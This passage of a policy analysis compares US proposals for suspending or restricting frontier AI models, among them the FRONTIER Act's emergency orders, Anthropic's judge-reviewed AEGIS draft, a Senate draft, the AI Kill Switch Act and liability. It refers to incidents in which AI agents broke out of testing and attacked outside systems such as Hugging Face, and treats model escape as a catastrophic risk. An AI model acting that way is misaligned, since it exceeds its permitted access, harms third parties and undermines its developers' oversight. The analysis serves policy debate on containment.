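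The definition of a catastrophic risk is close to the one in New York's RAISE Act, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The causes it covers include help with biological or cyber weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" describes the risk and not clearly the harm. Suppose tests show that a released model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. The secretary could argue that the risk is already present, and the developer could answer that no harm is about to happen. The secretary has the better case on the text alone, but a court might hesitate to read an emergency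 power so broadly.

The secretary's order could stop the model entirely, restrict particular users, uses or means of access, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. In the order, the secretary has to identify the conduct that creates the risk, state what would end the restriction, and describe any fix that would help. However, the bill doesn't require the secretary to choose the mildest measure that would work, and the secretary can issue an order even when a fix exists.

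The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk is too urgent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing. A final order requires a full written finding with its factual basis. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on new findings.

Suppose an American competitor of Fjordlys, training the same model throughout April, receives a provisional order on 10 April. It has until 20 April to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. The decision may not come until 20 May. Without a final order, the provisional one lapses on 25 May at the latest. By then the company's rental has been over for more than three weeks, and it has lost 20 days of computing worth about $173 million. It can still resume training from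 the parameters saved on 10 April if it finds other chips.

Court review is the weakest part of the scheme. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would decide whether the facts had justified it. The bill limits abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts, but one order would be enough for an official who wanted to ruin a training run.

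An order would also bind anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, probably including a cloud provider that kept the machines running. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless it provides otherwise, an order covers modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order through distillation.

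The power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not reach a dangerous smaller model. The new official administering the act could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms may let developers build the same abilities with fewer operations. Allowing only increases is wrong for a law about catastrophic risk, even if it reassures small companies.

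The bill would give federal officials their only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of the June letter on the same grounds. But BIS might still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence, and models below the threshold would not be protected.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for closing gaps in a developer's precautions early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism is sound because the bill lets independent evaluators recommend fixes to the largest developers, who must say what they will do about them, but the government can impose restrictions only in an emergency. If officials could order a developer to strengthen a network barrier early, they might not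 need to halt a model later.

Officials also need someone to report the problem to them. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire one. At a smaller company, an employee may be the only person with evidence about a training run and a motive to share it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, notes that employees can submit incident reports but that the bill omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft.

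The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment provisions after the Hugging Face incident.

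According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill by 1 December and might proceed without Obernolte. The original bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, while her version would leave stricter state laws in place. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. She had published a summary in November but no new text.

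### Anthropic's draft and the judge

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk, on the scale used in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

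Having a judge review the government's reasons first addresses the main defect of the June order, which took effect before anyone independent had seen them. The delay need not be long, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when the evidence is ready. But it would be too long for an attack already in progress, and neither the department nor a judge can act on an attack that the developer hasn't noticed.

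The draft's narrow grounds for action may restrict the government more than the judge would. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft covers risk as well as past harm, so the department could argue that a small break-in showed what a model might do next. But it would still have to persuade a judge that something far worse than the Hugging Face incident was imminent.

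Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He is right compared with the government's action in June, because the draft would close off other agencies' powers. But the country may not lose much, since the legal basis for the June order was doubtful.

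AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes a more favourable assessment from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. He called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Other criticism concerns the evidence, because developers could pay the independent evaluators who would review them and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. Payment could not depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to please the developer. The government could instead assign evaluators and charge developers for them.

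The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the aim was to let the department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", based on an evaluator's assessment. This is a better test than the one in the leaked draft, which relied on a forecast that a catastrophe was near. Such a forecast depends largely on what unknown people intend to do, while an evaluator can measure a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards.

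Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise the parts of the draft that override state laws, so that states could still regulate matters such as a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported the planned revision on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft is still a private proposal, and no member of Congress is known to have introduced it.

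### The Senate draft, shutdown powers and disclosure

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports. Negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe releases, though companies could challenge a block in federal court.

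This design lets officials act before a crisis. If auditors had found weak barriers around OpenAI's agents in June, the secretary could have asked for proof that the company was fixing them. Much depends on how "reasonable" is defined, which the reports don't specify. A developer could usually defend itself by showing that it took the same precautions as its competitors, but that would be a poor defence if the whole industry's precautions were inadequate.

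On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. They do not appear to have introduced it by early December.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require covered companies to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to stop their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is in the Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends.

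The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it would not have covered that attack. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, and the agents were using an unreleased model in a test. The September incident would probably not be covered either, because OpenAI was still training the model. An exemption for tests is sensible when a model misbehaves inside a closed environment, because tests are meant to find such behaviour, but the exemption should end when the model reaches somebody else's computer.

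Other proposals would only require developers to provide information. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran's bill in the US House of Representatives, would require certain developers to report to the commerce secretary. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Officials can't learn this from a chip count, and it matters because models may improve faster than evaluators can test them if AI systems do a growing share of a developer's research. But such a disclosure would justify only a closer look, not a halt, because using AI in research is not itself harmful.

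### Liability and the case against new rules

The state could make developers pay for the harm their models cause instead of trying to predict which models are dangerous. If a model damages a company's systems, the company can sue the developer, and the prospect of a large judgment gives the developer a reason to be careful. The developer, who knows most about the model, decides which precautions are worth the cost.

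Liability works well for harm that money can repair. Hugging Face, for example, could put a price on investigating an intrusion and rebuilding its systems. But a developer can't pay out more than it has, so liability works badly for a catastrophe. Fjordlys has sales of $40 million a year, so a $1 billion judgment would equal 25 years of sales. The company would go bankrupt whether the damage was $1 billion or $100 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference, which may be hard if an attacker used several tools.

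Liability and emergency powers can coexist. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap in which the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asks for both, along with mandatory incident reports. Anthropic's draft would also preserve liability under state common law, according to Cimino.

The White House has mostly opposed new rules. President Trump said in September that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters. Seven months earlier, his administration told Utah's senate leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Utah Senate.

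OpenAI's conduct in September offers some support for this position, since the company stopped its own run and paused other work without being ordered to. A company under pressure from competitors might not do the same next time, especially if the pause were expensive and the incident still secret. Without new rules, companies still face intervention, as happened in June, but under powers that Congress wrote for other purposes and with little warning of what will trigger them.

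### The proposals compared

The table shows each proposal's status in early December 2026. Bills before the current Congress lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, so new versions are likely, but Trump can veto them.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (Anderljung and colleagues; Hawley–Blumenthal framework) | Plan to develop or deploy a frontier model | Licensing body | Refusal or withdrawal of a licence | Not law |
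| Sanders and Casar bills | More than 10²⁵ operations | Congress, in advance | Pause until a federal review process exists | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce secretary, with later court review | Suspension or partial restriction, including of training | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | Near-term risk of similar gravity from listed causes | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Halt to a model's release or use | Private draft under revision |
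| Senate draft | Lack of reasonable precautions, or an unsafe model | Commerce Department, subject to challenge in court | Audits and possibly blocked releases | Apparently not introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown | In committee |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Use of AI to develop new models | No decision needed | Disclosure | Policy proposal |
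| Liability | Actual harm | Courts | Damages | Partly covered by existing state law |

The most common ground for stopping a model in these proposals is fear of a specific, very large harm. Only the Sanders and Casar bills rely on the number of operations alone. None of the proposals would stop a model because it was trained on rented computers.

### A start-up adapting a small model

Suppose a start-up in Chicago rents 64 H100s for three days, for about $15,000, to adapt a free model with eight billion parameters to sort insurance claims. At 40 per cent of top speed, the chips perform about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fifteen-thousandth of the American threshold.

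Nothing in this case suggests a grave harm. The model might treat claimants unfairly, but insurance and discrimination law can deal with that when the company uses the model, and officials lose nothing by waiting until then. A report on the training would waste time, and an order to stop it would be indefensible.

The answer could change if the start-up were adapting a biology model to design more contagious viruses. The harm would be grave even though the run was tiny, and waiting for release could be disastrous because anyone could then copy the model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not apply below 10²⁶ operations, so officials would have to rely on laws about biological weapons. They would also need evidence of what the company was doing, which a cloud provider could not get from its billing records.

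### An American laboratory training on its own machines

If a company such as SpaceX trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a data centre it controls, the model might eventually help with weapons or hacking, so the possible harm is grave. At the start of the run, though, the only evidence is its size and perhaps the abilities of the company's previous model. That evidence justifies officials in asking questions but not in stopping the run.

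While a company is training a model on text, officials can probably wait for test results as long as the parameters are secure. Once the company gives the model tools and lets it act, officials have good reason to ask what it can reach and who is watching it. If tests of a partly trained version then show that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company should restrict access and strengthen security before it continues training. A complete halt would be justified if the company refused, or if further training was likely to make the model much more dangerous before anyone could secure it.

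Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could decide to stop or restrict a model during training. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to agree. Published accounts mainly describe the judge's power over a model's release or use, so it is unclear whether that power would cover an unfinished training run. The legal test should be the same for a developer that owns its machines, but an order would be harder to enforce because no outside cloud provider could disconnect them.

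### A Chinese subsidiary renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia

The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Johor. Their combined processing performance is about 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the 12 million allowed without a licence under the November 2026 BIS rule. In 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed, the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 3 per cent of the American threshold, so they are unlikely to produce a frontier model.

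Officials don't have enough evidence to justify stopping this rental as an emergency measure against a dangerous model. They know only the customer's nationality and how many chips it rents, and the customer might be using the chips to answer its own users' questions rather than to train a model. But BIS is trying to prevent a different harm, the gradual growth of a rival country's computing power. It doesn't need evidence about a particular model for that, just as it doesn't ask what each restricted chip would compute before refusing to let an exporter ship it to China.

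That purpose also explains why BIS does not wait for a model's release, since withdrawing the chips afterwards would not undo the training. Short of a refusal, the company could rent 757 chips without exceeding the limit, or BIS could grant a licence on condition that the data centre reports how the customer uses the chips. For a rental of this size, the reporting condition seems more proportionate than a refusal, unless the company has military links or is one of several related customers. BIS makes the decision, and companies have little opportunity to challenge it in court.

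US policy may soon shift towards refusing access. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to attach a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Under that version, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. Because the ban would be statutory, BIS could not treat an online shop differently from a weapons laboratory.

### A model that attacks outside systems during training

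The strongest of the four cases for intervention is an agent breaking into another company's servers during a training run. It combines the more serious conduct of July with the setting of September. Officials can point to an event instead of a prediction, and they can't wait for the model's release because the harm has already begun.

The developer should cut the agent's network access at once, then stop the run. It should keep the records and the latest copy of the parameters, because deleting them immediately would destroy the evidence needed to find out what else the agent had reached. If the developer does not respond, a cloud provider hosting the run can disconnect the machines, as many rental contracts would presumably allow.

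Once the attack has stopped, it might be safe to let the developer resume training the same model without outside connections. A ban on tool use would then be enough. A few idle days would do little harm compared with a second break-in, so a longer halt makes sense if the developer can't explain how the agent got out, or if other companies' systems may still contain software that it left behind.

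Yet the pending bills would not clearly let officials impose even the milder measure. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report a loss of control even if no one was harmed, but officials could issue an order only if there was a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a software company may not meet that test, while one at a hospital network or a power company might. Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover an unreleased model.

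A separate power with a lower threshold would fit this case better. After a confirmed attack on an outside system, an official could order the developer to keep the model off external networks for perhaps seven days. Extending the order would require a judge's approval. During that week, an independent evaluator could inspect the barrier between the model and those networks. If the barrier held, the developer could resume training with the same chips and number of operations as before.
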